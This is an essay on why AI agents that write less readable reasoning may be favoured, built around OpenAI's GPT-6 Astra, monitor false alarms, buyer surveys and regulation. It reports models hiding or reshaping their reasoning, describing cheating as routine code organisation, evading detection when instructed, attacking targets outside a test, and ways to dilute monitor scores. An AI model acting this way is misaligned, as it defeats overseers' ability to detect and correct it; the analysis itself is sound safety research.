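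Selection can create a similar conflict. Laboratories want a model with both a clean record and high scores, but cheating can raise scores. Suppose the laboratory in the example releases the top scorer among its 73 remaining models, and each faulty model is twice as likely to come top as each sound one. The chance of releasing a model with a silent fault is then about 31%, well above the 20% it started with. In this case, choosing by monitor results and scores together favours silent faults over sound models.

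A model's reasoning can also fail to reveal a fault without any pressure from a monitor. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models on three tasks, using either a correct reward or a flawed one that favoured the wrong behaviour. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the flawed reward favoured going over it. Both rewards depended only on the final answer, so the models had nothing to gain by hiding their reasoning.

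The models trained on flawed rewards did the wrong thing in 87% of runs on average, and the monitor flagged only 18% of those runs. In the word-limit task, they mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. The researchers suggest that a model tends to reason about what its prompt says, even when training has taught it to do something else. Describing the reward in the prompt during training made the models much more open about it.

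The monitor read the task and the reasoning but not the answer, so it missed problems that a simple word count would have caught. A laboratory would also test a model many times, and a monitor that flags 18% of bad runs would soon raise suspicions about a model that misbehaves in most of them. In another task, the models learned to rate answers from Google's Gemini above equally good ones from Claude. The monitor almost never flagged this bias, which would be harder for a laboratory to catch.

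These results suggest that the example's even split between visible and silent faults may be too optimistic, at least for faults that come from flawed rewards. They also make it harder to tell whether monitors are responsible when a laboratory finds mostly silent faults in its released models. The laboratory may have filtered out the visible faults, or its training may have produced few of them. It could only tell which by examining the candidates it rejected.

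## Why are developers releasing agents that write out less of their reasoning?

Developers would have good reasons to shorten written reasoning even if nobody monitored it. Text takes time and money to produce, and a more capable model can often solve a problem in fewer written steps. The best-documented example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which writes less than its predecessor, does better on most tests and is harder to monitor. There seems to be no public record of a developer choosing a terser model to avoid flags, although OpenAI cited Astra's low number of flags as a point in its favour.

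### The price of written reasoning

Each token the model writes takes another pass through the network, so longer reasoning uses more computing and delays the answer. Customers who buy access by the token also pay for the reasoning as output. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists September 2026 prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Suppose two agents each take 100 steps to move a company's records to a new database. The readable agent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per step and the terse one writes 400. Their work is otherwise identical.

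| | Terse agent | Readable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 40,000 tokens, $2 | 200,000 tokens, $10 |
| Commands, code and messages | 60,000 tokens, $3 | 60,000 tokens, $3 |
| Files and results read | 600,000 tokens, $6 | 600,000 tokens, $6 |
| Total | $11 | $19 |

The readable agent costs $8 (73%) more. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, writing the extra text also takes about 27 minutes. OpenAI offers a mode of Astra that is up to twice as fast for twice the price, so it presumably expects some customers to pay that much to save time.

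This calculation counts each token once, but an agent usually sends the model its whole record again at every step. If the record keeps all the earlier reasoning, the readable agent's model has to process an extra 1,600 × (100 × 99 ÷ 2) tokens, or about 7.9 million. OpenAI charges a separate rate for text that a model has recently processed. If that rate were a tenth of the normal one, these extra tokens would add about $7.90.

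The total amount of reasoning an agent re-reads grows with the square of the number of steps, which gives developers a strong reason to drop or summarise old reasoning on long tasks. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) describes one such method, Prefix Sliding, which keeps the opening prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning and discards many of the tokens in between.

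Who gains from shorter reasoning depends on how the developer charges. Under a flat subscription, the developer pays for the computing, so shorter reasoning saves it money directly. If customers pay by the token, a wordy model brings in more revenue per task but looks expensive compared with a more concise rival. Kahn reports that many businesses were already complaining about the cost of the most advanced models when Astra came out.

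It is unclear how many of them would switch over a 73% difference. Use would be about 45% lower at the price sensitivity that Demirer and colleagues measured between hosts of the same model, but only about 3% lower under the much weaker relationship in *State of AI*.

Developers also openly offer shorter reasoning as an option. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models came in three sizes, each with five or six settings for reasoning effort, as Raschka notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026).

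These costs can easily outweigh the cost of false alarms. The two agents here write reasoning in the same five-to-one ratio as the agents in the earlier model, where the readable agent needed an extra 0.39 minutes of checking per task because of false alarms. If a reviewer's time costs a dollar a minute, that is 39 cents, compared with $8 for the tokens. The two costs would be equal if each false alarm took almost three and a half hours to check, at a cost of about $206. The difference is smaller for short tasks. With a tenth of the text and the same number of false alarms, the tokens would cost 80 cents, about twice as much as the checking.

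A monitor can also make readable reasoning more expensive even when it raises no flags, because someone has to pay for the monitor to read it. At Astra's input price, reading the extra 160,000 tokens once would cost $1.60, four times the cost of the extra false alarms. Monitoring would then account for about a fifth of what the terse agent saves, mostly because of the cost of reading. A cheaper monitor would reduce this cost, while one that re-read the whole record at every step would increase it.

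OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, "with significant compute cost". TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) gives a figure of 20% for the compute used to monitor OpenAI's own systems, but doesn't explain what it is 20% of.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Astra got better results than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with less text. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model carries out tasks on a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, while Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra succeeded on 42.4% of tasks and Sol on 30.3%, and Astra used substantially fewer output tokens. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls the model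 "significantly more token efficient" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

The gains were uneven. OpenAI's own comparison gives Astra 61.2 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, barely above Sol's 60.9.

Astra also behaved better on most of OpenAI's tests. In one test, which used computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of unwanted outcomes was 2.4% for Astra and 22.0% for Sol. When OpenAI added auto-review, an automatic check that can refuse risky actions, the rates were 1.8% and 4.3%. These rates measure what the models did, so Astra couldn't have improved its score just by writing less.

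Outside testers found some serious misbehaviour. In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

These results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that also measures how easy the model is to monitor. It uses the tests by Guan and colleagues, which do involve reasoning monitors. Even when nobody asked the models to hide anything, Astra's written reasoning was less informative than Sol's for most lengths of reasoning.

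Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter reasoning that left out evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote little or no reasoning more often than Sol did. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at length. In two tests, some of the gap remained because a change researchers made to the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a different, plausible rationale.

Astra's actions and final answers were easier to interpret than Sol's, but a monitor that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra. When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection in adversarial tests, Astra did so more successfully than Sol.

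In the launch announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but mentions only the adversarial tests and not that monitorability also fell in ordinary conditions. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* calls OpenAI's statements otherwise excellent, but argues that they seem to downplay how much monitorability has been lost.

### Did the terser model get fewer flags?

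OpenAI also compared how often its misalignment monitor flagged the two models on the same work. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had each model complete that turn with simulated tools. The monitor then classified any bad behaviour by type and severity.

The monitor raised serious flags on 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). It raised less serious flags on 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. OpenAI's earlier account of its internal monitoring gave no figures for less serious alerts, but these results suggest that such alerts could be very frequent.

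So the terser model received fewer flags, as expected from the five-link argument. But some of the reduction is probably due to better behaviour, since Astra misbehaved much less often in tests that judged its actions. Some may also be due to fewer false alarms or to misconduct that the monitor missed. OpenAI doesn't report how much each of these contributed. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common with Astra. Such searches appear in an agent's commands however little it writes, so the increase fits the idea that terseness hid some other problems, but a single category is weak evidence.

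Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra might have behaved better because it thought it was being tested. When OpenAI removed the cases where either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% in the full set. This check can't exclude cases where a model recognised a test but didn't write that down, which may be more common in a model that writes less.

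More direct evidence about false alarms comes from a set of impossible coding tasks, in which the monitor wrongly flagged more of Sol's harmless runs than Astra's, even when the two models wrote similar amounts. Sol's reasoning in those runs included shortcuts that it had tried and then undone, which looked suspicious, like agent A's remark in the invoicing example. This suggests that what an agent writes affects how often the monitor wrongly flags it. Because the amounts were similar, it doesn't show that writing more leads to more false alarms.

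When the models did cheat on these tasks, Sol tended to write openly about getting round the rule, while Astra often described the same thing as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI thinks this vaguer wording partly explains why the monitor missed more of Astra's cheating when both models wrote little, but doesn't take it as proof that Astra was hiding anything. Still, Sol's frankness put it at a disadvantage both when it cheated and when it didn't.

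The time needed to investigate these flags probably wouldn't have given OpenAI much reason to prefer Astra. Sol had 39 more serious flags than Astra, and even if each took an hour to investigate, that would add only 2.6 seconds per task. If people also checked the less serious flags, Sol's would take 3.5 seconds more per task than Astra's at a minute per flag, or 35 seconds more at ten minutes per flag. By comparison, Astra saves roughly 35 minutes per task on OSWorld, although the tasks there are different and much of that time may not be spent on reasoning.

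### The dispute over Astra's design

Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, in Astra. Unlike an ordinary transformer, a looped one sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block, several times if necessary, before the model writes each token. The model can therefore take more reasoning steps per token, and nobody can read the intermediate results.

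Developers are releasing these agents to cut computing costs. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones while using 50–90% less computing. Rivals may also find it harder to copy such a model by training on its reasoning, because less of the reasoning is written out.

The report alarmed several safety researchers. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if it was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July when OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators had worked out what happened largely by reading the models' reasoning. Wildeford thought it would be a mistake to move away from evidence that had just proved so useful.

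Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was worried that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", as he wrote in a post quoted by TNW. The safety case for reading a model's reasoning depends partly on the model needing to write it out, so this ability would weaken that case.

Others worried less about Astra itself than about what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued that even if OpenAI went no further, other companies might. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had a similar fear but blamed the press coverage, saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper that urged developers to protect monitorability.

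Such a race would be a form of selection pressure, but monitors need not contribute to it. A company that believed its competitors were getting better or cheaper models from unwritten reasoning would have a reason to copy them even if it had never seen a monitor raise a false alarm.

OpenAI disputed The Information's report. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), the company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that OpenAI didn't intend this. The company also denied that the model thinks in a hidden layer. Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

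OpenAI has confirmed fairly little about the architecture. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This implies that Astra uses some looping, but not how much. Pachocki promised further details. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. TNW also mentions reports, which OpenAI hadn't confirmed, that the company deliberately made Astra's output less visible to improve its abilities.

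### OpenAI's November study

Two months later, OpenAI published its study of how the stages of building a model affect monitorability. The researchers measured two proxies for monitorability instead of counting what monitors caught. *No-CoT capability* is what a model can do without writing any reasoning, and *CoT controllability* is how well a model can change the form or content of its reasoning when asked.

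The first proxy matters because a model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. As for the second, OpenAI had explained in earlier work on controllability that a model may look safer than it is if it can reshape its reasoning when it knows a monitor is reading.

To measure controllability, researchers give a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compares models at similar lengths. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

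Astra isn't the only model that can control its reasoning. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

The November study found that stronger base models and some architecture changes let models do more without written reasoning. The researchers judged base models by their *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so a lower score is better. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can make a model better at controlling its reasoning.

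The effect of better base models is probably the hardest for developers to avoid, because pretraining produces these models by teaching them to predict the next token. A developer who makes a better base model will tend to make one that needs to write less, even without trying to. In the evidence that draganover compiled, models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict the next token better, were consistently more able to work without written reasoning.

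The study also helps interpret OpenAI's statements about Astra's architecture. In September the company was "quite confident" that architecture didn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But control is only one of the two proxies. Looping could still have shortened Astra's reasoning by helping it do more without writing. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports a broader claim by OpenAI, that the loss of monitorability had little or nothing to do with recurrent depth, and expresses doubt about it.

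OpenAI calls the two proxies imperfect. A model may still write out its reasoning on problems it can solve without writing, and it may disguise its reasoning only when asked. Neither proxy accounts for evidence from a model's actions, which became more informative with Astra. The researchers still think the two together support their prediction that monitoring will get harder. The study is about monitorability, and its proxies don't measure how often monitors flag harmless work.

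### Ability, cost or flags?

OpenAI says the decline occurred because Astra can solve problems "with fewer written steps" and has more control over its reasoning on simpler tasks. The November study supports this explanation, as does the finding that most of the gap between Astra and Sol closed when Astra wrote more. Ability seems enough to explain much of the shorter reasoning.

OpenAI has a financial reason to welcome shorter reasoning, whether or not it aimed for it. The company describes the reduction as unintentional but also advertises the model's efficiency, and both statements could be sincere. Deliberate shortening would have risks, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that compressing a model's reasoning was one of the treatments that made its test models less monitorable.

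Another motive is to protect a model from copying, but this mostly affects who can see the reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* discusses the importance of protecting exact reasoning traces. A company can hide these traces from customers while its own monitor still reads every word, so protecting them doesn't require a terser model. Looping, by contrast, leaves less text for anyone to read.

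Training pressure is harder to rule out. OpenAI is only "fairly confident" that nothing in Astra's training directly graded its reasoning to any significant extent, and it has missed such grading in earlier models. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small experimental run where training put pressure on the model's reasoning. The share of its cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned cheating about as often as before. The experiment wasn't part of any released model, and it measured what the model left out rather than how much it wrote.

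Monitoring might also make a model's reasoning shorter, even without any training or selection. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote disproportionately less when told that a monitor would read its reasoning. But this doesn't explain why Astra also wrote less than Sol in tests without that warning.

Flags could have caused the change only if someone at OpenAI preferred a terser version because it set off the monitor less, and nothing in the company's explanation suggests that anyone did. OpenAI plans to address false alarms by continuing to calibrate the monitor. It also regards the loss of monitorability as a problem, and is looking for ways to reverse Astra's greater control over its reasoning in future models. It says it won't accept further decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.

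Having fewer serious flags may still have helped Astra get released. OpenAI justified the release, despite the decline in monitorability, by citing the model's better results on alignment tests, and it highlighted the drop in serious flags as one of them. A model could get fewer flags partly because it gives the monitor less to read. This is close to Schulz's concern about using monitor results to choose between models. But OpenAI also had evidence of better behaviour that didn't depend on reading the reasoning, and it might well have released Astra without the flag counts.

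OpenAI also wants future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger its safeguards. If developers judged progress only by counting how often monitors flag a model, they would have a reason to favour models that give monitors less to flag. They could check for this by comparing the flags with misconduct visible in the models' actions.

Since Astra's release, customers have had their own reason to care about flags. Its misalignment monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user reviews it. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops instead. OpenAI warned that this could happen to legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Unlike the misuse classifiers on Fable 5, this is a reasoning monitor that interrupts users. If models that write out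 more of their reasoning set it off more often, users could now notice and switch models.

The customers quoted in OpenAI's announcement don't mention how much of its reasoning Astra writes out. Higgsfield, which makes AI tools for creative work, found that Astra used up to 20% fewer tokens than other models it had tested. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, called Astra's reports clearer and more concise, and the trading firm Jane Street found its messages easier for developers to follow. OpenAI chose these quotes, so they are better evidence of what it thought would attract buyers than of what most buyers thought. Cognition and Jane Street were also praising what Astra writes for people, which can become clearer even while its reasoning gets shorter.

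Sales figures alone wouldn't answer the question either. Astra was more capable than Sol, worked faster and misbehaved less, so customers could have moved to it for any of those reasons. The effort setting people choose after the monitor interrupts them would be more informative, because it changes how much the model writes while the model stays the same.

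## Do buyers and regulators ask for readable reasoning?

Business buyers often ask for security, audit records and other safeguards, but there is little sign that they ask specifically for readable reasoning. Most couldn't check it, because the largest providers show customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning. Those providers still charge for the full text, so buyers can see the cost of written reasoning more easily than its benefits.

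### What buyers say they want

The largest recent survey comes from Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software and paid for the research. The polling firm Censuswide asked 1,501 IT decision-makers to pick up to three criteria that most influenced their final choice of AI tools.

| Criterion | All | UK | US | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accountability | 47.3% | 38.0% | 44.6% | 59.3% |
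| Speed of implementation | 42.6% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 49.7% |
| Vendor's reputation or an existing relationship | 37.7% | 36.2% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Total cost | 36.5% | 32.2% | 31.6% | 45.7% |
| Ready-made integration | 36.0% | 30.4% | 37.2% | 40.5% |

Accountability came first, but that doesn't show that buyers want readable reasoning, because Jitterbit's category combines security, auditability, traceability, guardrails and controls on responsible use. Someone worried about leaked customer data would choose the same category as someone who wanted to read an agent's reasoning, and a log of the agent's actions might satisfy both.

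The list also has no option for how well a tool does its job, so the survey can't show whether buyers would give up any performance for accountability. Brazil's figure is high partly because respondents there ticked more criteria, about 2.4 each compared with 1.8 in the UK, which raised the score for every criterion.

Jitterbit, which advertises its products as accountable AI, overstates a survey result in its press release *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026). It presents accountability as the most important factor for 47% of respondents, but they had only put it among their top three.

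Two smaller surveys come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. In the first, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. One executive said that all the models now did most tasks well enough, so price mattered much more. The fourth link of the argument depends on models being nearly equal in this way.

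The second survey comes closest to showing demand for readable reasoning. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at large companies. Of these, 54% said that reasoning models had sped up their use of AI, and one reason they gave was greater trust "through accuracy and explainability". They also mentioned faster results, less work on prompts and easier integration, so it isn't clear how much explainability mattered. Some may also have meant the explanation in a model's final answer rather than its reasoning.

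More than a third of the same executives preferred closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, and data security was among the reasons. The models that hide their reasoning are mostly closed. These buyers may have wanted to read the reasoning, but they evidently cared more about other things. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers warn that it may over-represent companies further ahead with AI.

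Many buyers also lack the time to compare agents closely. A third of those in a survey covered by Fortune (2026) said their main obstacle was that they couldn't research and test new tools. But more than 60% of business buyers pay for some kind of trial, according to Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*. In the earlier model, the readable agent's extra false alarms showed up within a few hundred tasks, while its extra successes took far more tasks to detect. A trial of a few hundred tasks would therefore make the readable agent look worse than it is, if a monitor was running and somebody counted the flags.

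Forrester also reports that purchases with generative AI features involve 14 people on average, twice as many as purchases without them. A larger group is more likely to include someone from the security team who has to deal with the flags, which would strengthen a weak point in the five-link argument. The group would probably also include someone who wants good audit records.

### Price and customisation in the Chinese model debate

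American companies' use of Chinese models is a useful check on the surveys because it shows what some buyers did. The models are *open-weight*, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A company that does so can read all of the model's reasoning and run its own monitor on it.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) concluded in a joint report that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. Their seven-month investigation drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. None of their headline findings mentions visible reasoning as an attraction.

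Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, so much of this use would not show up in the usual figures on AI spending.

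These companies gained access to full reasoning, but apparently as a side effect of wanting a cheap model they could adapt. Being able to adapt a model could also make its reasoning less readable, since a company could retrain it to write less. The three companies are also not very typical, because the committees chose them for their use of Chinese models, in an investigation about national security. Airbnb had earlier said its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

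The investigation also shows how slowly a buyer might react to false alarms. DoorDash estimated that it could need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. In 2025, Wang, Xu and colleagues had heard similar complaints from companies that had written pages of instructions for one developer's model and didn't know whether another model would follow them. An organisation like this may put up with many interruptions before it switches, although a programmer with two agents open can switch in a minute.

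### Paying for reasoning that nobody can read

Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning to customers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, a second model writes a summary of the reasoning, and Claude's newer models omit the summary unless the customer asks for it. The customer also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back with the next message, so that Claude can continue from it. Several of the newer models may refuse if someone asks them to include their reasoning in the answer.

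According to the guide, the summaries are meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds that the encryption is meant to stop other companies from training their models on Claude's reasoning. Some had got round it by editing the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. On the newest models, the system now returns an error if the earlier messages have changed.

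OpenAI has much the same arrangement. According to its developer guide, customers can't see the raw reasoning but can request a summary, though some have to verify their organisation first. OpenAI also discards stored reasoning when a customer moves a conversation to a different family of models, which it says is to prevent copying by rivals. OpenAI doesn't explain in the guide why it hides the raw reasoning.

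Google used to show developers the full text of its models' reasoning. It removed this from its programming interface and then, in May 2025, from AI Studio, the website where developers try out its models. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on its developer forum, Google replied that very few users of the Gemini app read the model's thoughts, so summaries made a better product. It accepted that developers had good reasons to want the full text, which it predicted could become "a critical requirement" as models did more of their work while reasoning. According to *Gemini thinking*, its documentation for developers, Google still offers summaries.

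The same thread has the clearest evidence of buyers who wanted readable reasoning enough to act on it. VentureBeat reported that developers used the reasoning to find out where a model had gone wrong, and some on the forum said they could no longer diagnose faults. One said they would move all their applications to other models unless the full reasoning came back. Another now found DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, more valuable than Gemini. These are a few annoyed forum users, and nobody knows how many left. But their complaints show that selection can favour readable agents for a reason unrelated to safety.

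Both Anthropic and OpenAI charge for all the reasoning a model writes, including the part that customers don't see. OpenAI also shows customers how many reasoning tokens each request used. In the earlier example of moving a company's records, the readable agent cost $8 more than the terse one. A customer who can't read the extra text has no direct way to judge whether it was worth the money. Open-weight models avoid this problem, and not all of them are Chinese. OpenAI's gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning, as a user notes in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

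### A monitor that reads summaries

A customer who runs a reasoning monitor on Claude has to give the monitor the summary of Claude's reasoning. This changes the five-link argument, because a wordy agent and a terse one may produce summaries of similar length. The summary might also leave out a passing remark like agent A's about skipping a test. The monitor would then raise fewer false alarms on the wordy agent, and the customer would have less reason to prefer the terse one. But the summary might also leave out a remark that the monitor should flag.

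OpenAI's own misalignment monitor reads the model's full reasoning and can pause a customer's task. Customers may therefore be interrupted because of text they aren't allowed to see, and could switch models without learning whether long reasoning caused the interruptions.

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested monitoring on seven models. Their monitor read summaries of the reasoning for three Claude models and the full reasoning for the other four, including gpt-oss and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

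In one test, models made everyday choices, such as which flight to book. The researchers recorded each model's usual choice, then added a passing remark against that choice, such as criticism of how the airline treats workers. The remark changed the choice 31–53% of the time, depending on the model. The monitor was told exactly which remark to look for, but on average it detected the influence in only 16% of those cases. When the user openly told the model to act on the remark and hide having done so, the monitor detected the influence in 62% of cases, because models tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning.

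Summaries probably don't explain most of these misses. In another test, the position of the correct answers in worked examples always gave them away. Across six of the seven models, the monitor detected this pattern's influence in only 5% of changed answers, even though three of those six supplied their full reasoning. Summaries can also preserve the evidence. When the researchers rewrote the remarks about flights and similar choices so that a model had to work through a long chain of facts to use them, detection for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 6% to 76%.

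Still, the study doesn't compare the summary and the full text of the same reasoning, so it can't show how much a summary hides. Its main measure also ignores false alarms, and the squared G-mean, which it also reports, combines false alarms with misses. A provider has both versions, so it could easily run the comparison and report how many harmless tasks a monitor flags with each.

Buyers can make an agent harder to monitor without meaning to. When the researchers told the models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing, detection in the first test fell from 16% to 5%, but the remarks changed the models' choices almost as often as before. A company might write such an instruction to keep irrelevant details out of its agent's decisions, but it could make the bias harder to detect while barely reducing it.

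### Rules for public buyers

Governments buy a lot of software and could require readable reasoning in their contracts, but their best-known general rules are broader. The EU's AI Act, which covers private as well as public buyers, requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to allow "automatic recording of events (logs)". A record of an agent's inputs, commands and results could fit that description without containing any written reasoning. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but an official could write that explanation afterwards.

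In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in April 2025 (memorandum M-25-21) to keep monitoring the results of "high-impact" AI for poor performance and harmful effects. British government departments publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers what a tool is for and how people oversee it, but not its reasoning in each case.

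An agency that bought a terse agent could probably comply with all three rules. But these rules cover AI use in general, and individual contracts can require more, so the rules alone don't show what public buyers demand in practice.

### What developers have to report

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. TNW reports that developers who sign it must send a *model report* to the EU's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. The report must cover the developer's evaluations and safeguards, and any reports from outside evaluators. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs for every relevant evaluation, so that someone outside the company can assess the work. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

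TNW points out that only inputs and outputs remain when a model stops writing out its reasoning. A developer could presumably supply them as easily for a terse agent as for a readable one. If the reasoning itself counts as an output, the AI Office would at least see a few examples of how much a model writes and how clear it is. If only the final answer counts, the developer of a very opaque model could supply a complete set of samples.

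Five samples can help an outsider check whether a test makes sense and whether the developer scored it fairly, but they are a poor way to find rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaved in 1% of runs, five random samples would include at least one case only about 5% of the time.

The report also goes to a regulator, not to customers. It might still affect which models get released if the AI Office objected to one that had become much harder to monitor, but it can't help a buyer choose between two agents unless the developer publishes the results. OpenAI did publish Astra's monitorability results, but a buyer couldn't have learned from them what the difference from Sol meant for their own work.

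The outside evaluators' reports that go with the model report could be more useful, depending on what the evaluators can see. An evaluator could test a model's final answers without reading any of its reasoning, but one with access to the developer's monitoring records could check whether the developer chose a release candidate partly because it set off fewer flags.

### When a decision has to be explained

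Buyers in regulated work seem the most likely to want readable agents, because they may have to justify a decision to a patient, a customer or a court, but Jitterbit's figures only partly support this. Accountability influenced 65.5% of buyers in healthcare, compared with 47.3% overall. But it influenced only 48.5% in banking, finance and insurance and 34.3% in law, while it influenced 61.2% at software companies. Healthcare buyers may have been thinking mainly of the security of patients' records.

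Written reasoning can also be a bad explanation. Duzan and Cooper Stickland had models rate job applicants and decide how urgently patients needed care, adding details that should have made no difference, such as a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde. When such details shifted the models' judgments, the monitor detected their influence in 46% of hiring cases and 42% of medical ones. With an instruction to focus on the substance, these rates fell to 9% and 5%. If an employer kept this reasoning as its record of why it rejected someone, the record would often omit part of the cause.

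Stored reasoning could create legal problems even when the decision was sound. Suppose a bank's agent turns down a loan because the applicant's income is too low, but also writes, "The postcode suggests a poor area, but I should ignore that." If the applicant sued for discrimination and obtained the record, their lawyer would probably quote only the first half of that sentence. A terse agent that reached the same decision would have left nothing to quote. This resembles the false alarm on agent A, but a lawsuit could cost far more than fifteen minutes of an engineer's time.

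The bank might answer that the full sentence shows the agent ignoring the postcode, and that a lender with no record would look worse. Which of these considerations matters more to buyers is unknown, because the surveys don't cover this. A bank that uses Claude through Anthropic's API wouldn't have the sentence in readable form. It would have an encrypted copy and, if it had requested one, a summary. Anthropic notes that this reasoning can contain private information, and that the encryption hides it from anyone who inspects the record.

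## What would reward agents whose reasoning can be read?

Operators could stop penalising readable agents by changing how their monitors raise flags, though each change would mean more missed harm or more delay. For readable reasoning to be rewarded, somebody has to gain from it, as pilots gain from reporting their own mistakes. Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning, and laws could make opaque agents riskier to sell or use. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these measures would change which agents people choose. The closest evidence comes from training experiments, one of which measured a reasoning monitor's false alarms.

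### Changing how monitors raise flags

A monitor that flags a task whenever one passage looks suspicious has more chances to flag a wordy agent. Judging the whole task at once would reduce this effect. In the invoicing example, the monitor would read agent A's remark about skipping the slow test alongside the log showing that A ran it. But this might not reduce false alarms much. The physics monitors that Yeadon and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about a third of correct solutions, whether they read each solution whole or step by step.

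How the monitor combines the evidence also matters. Suppose it scores each passage out of 10 and takes the average. An agent that plainly admits sabotage in one passage, scoring 10, and writes 49 others scoring 1 averages only 1.18. Any agent could lower its average by adding low-scoring passages. A monitor that gives a single verdict on the whole record avoids this problem, but it might still overlook one short passage in a long transcript, and it can't give its verdict until the task is finished.

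Operators who need to act sooner could let the monitor block a step only when the agent's next action matches the worrying text. Agent A would then keep working unless it tried to leave out the test. This would weaken the second link by preventing the most disruptive false alarms, and it would add little delay. However, the monitor would miss harm that an agent plans openly but carries out in small, innocent-looking steps. The rule also favours silent agents when agents do misbehave. If both agents skip the test, the monitor blocks only A, because B has written nothing for its action to match. The operator would need a separate rule for actions that look bad by themselves.

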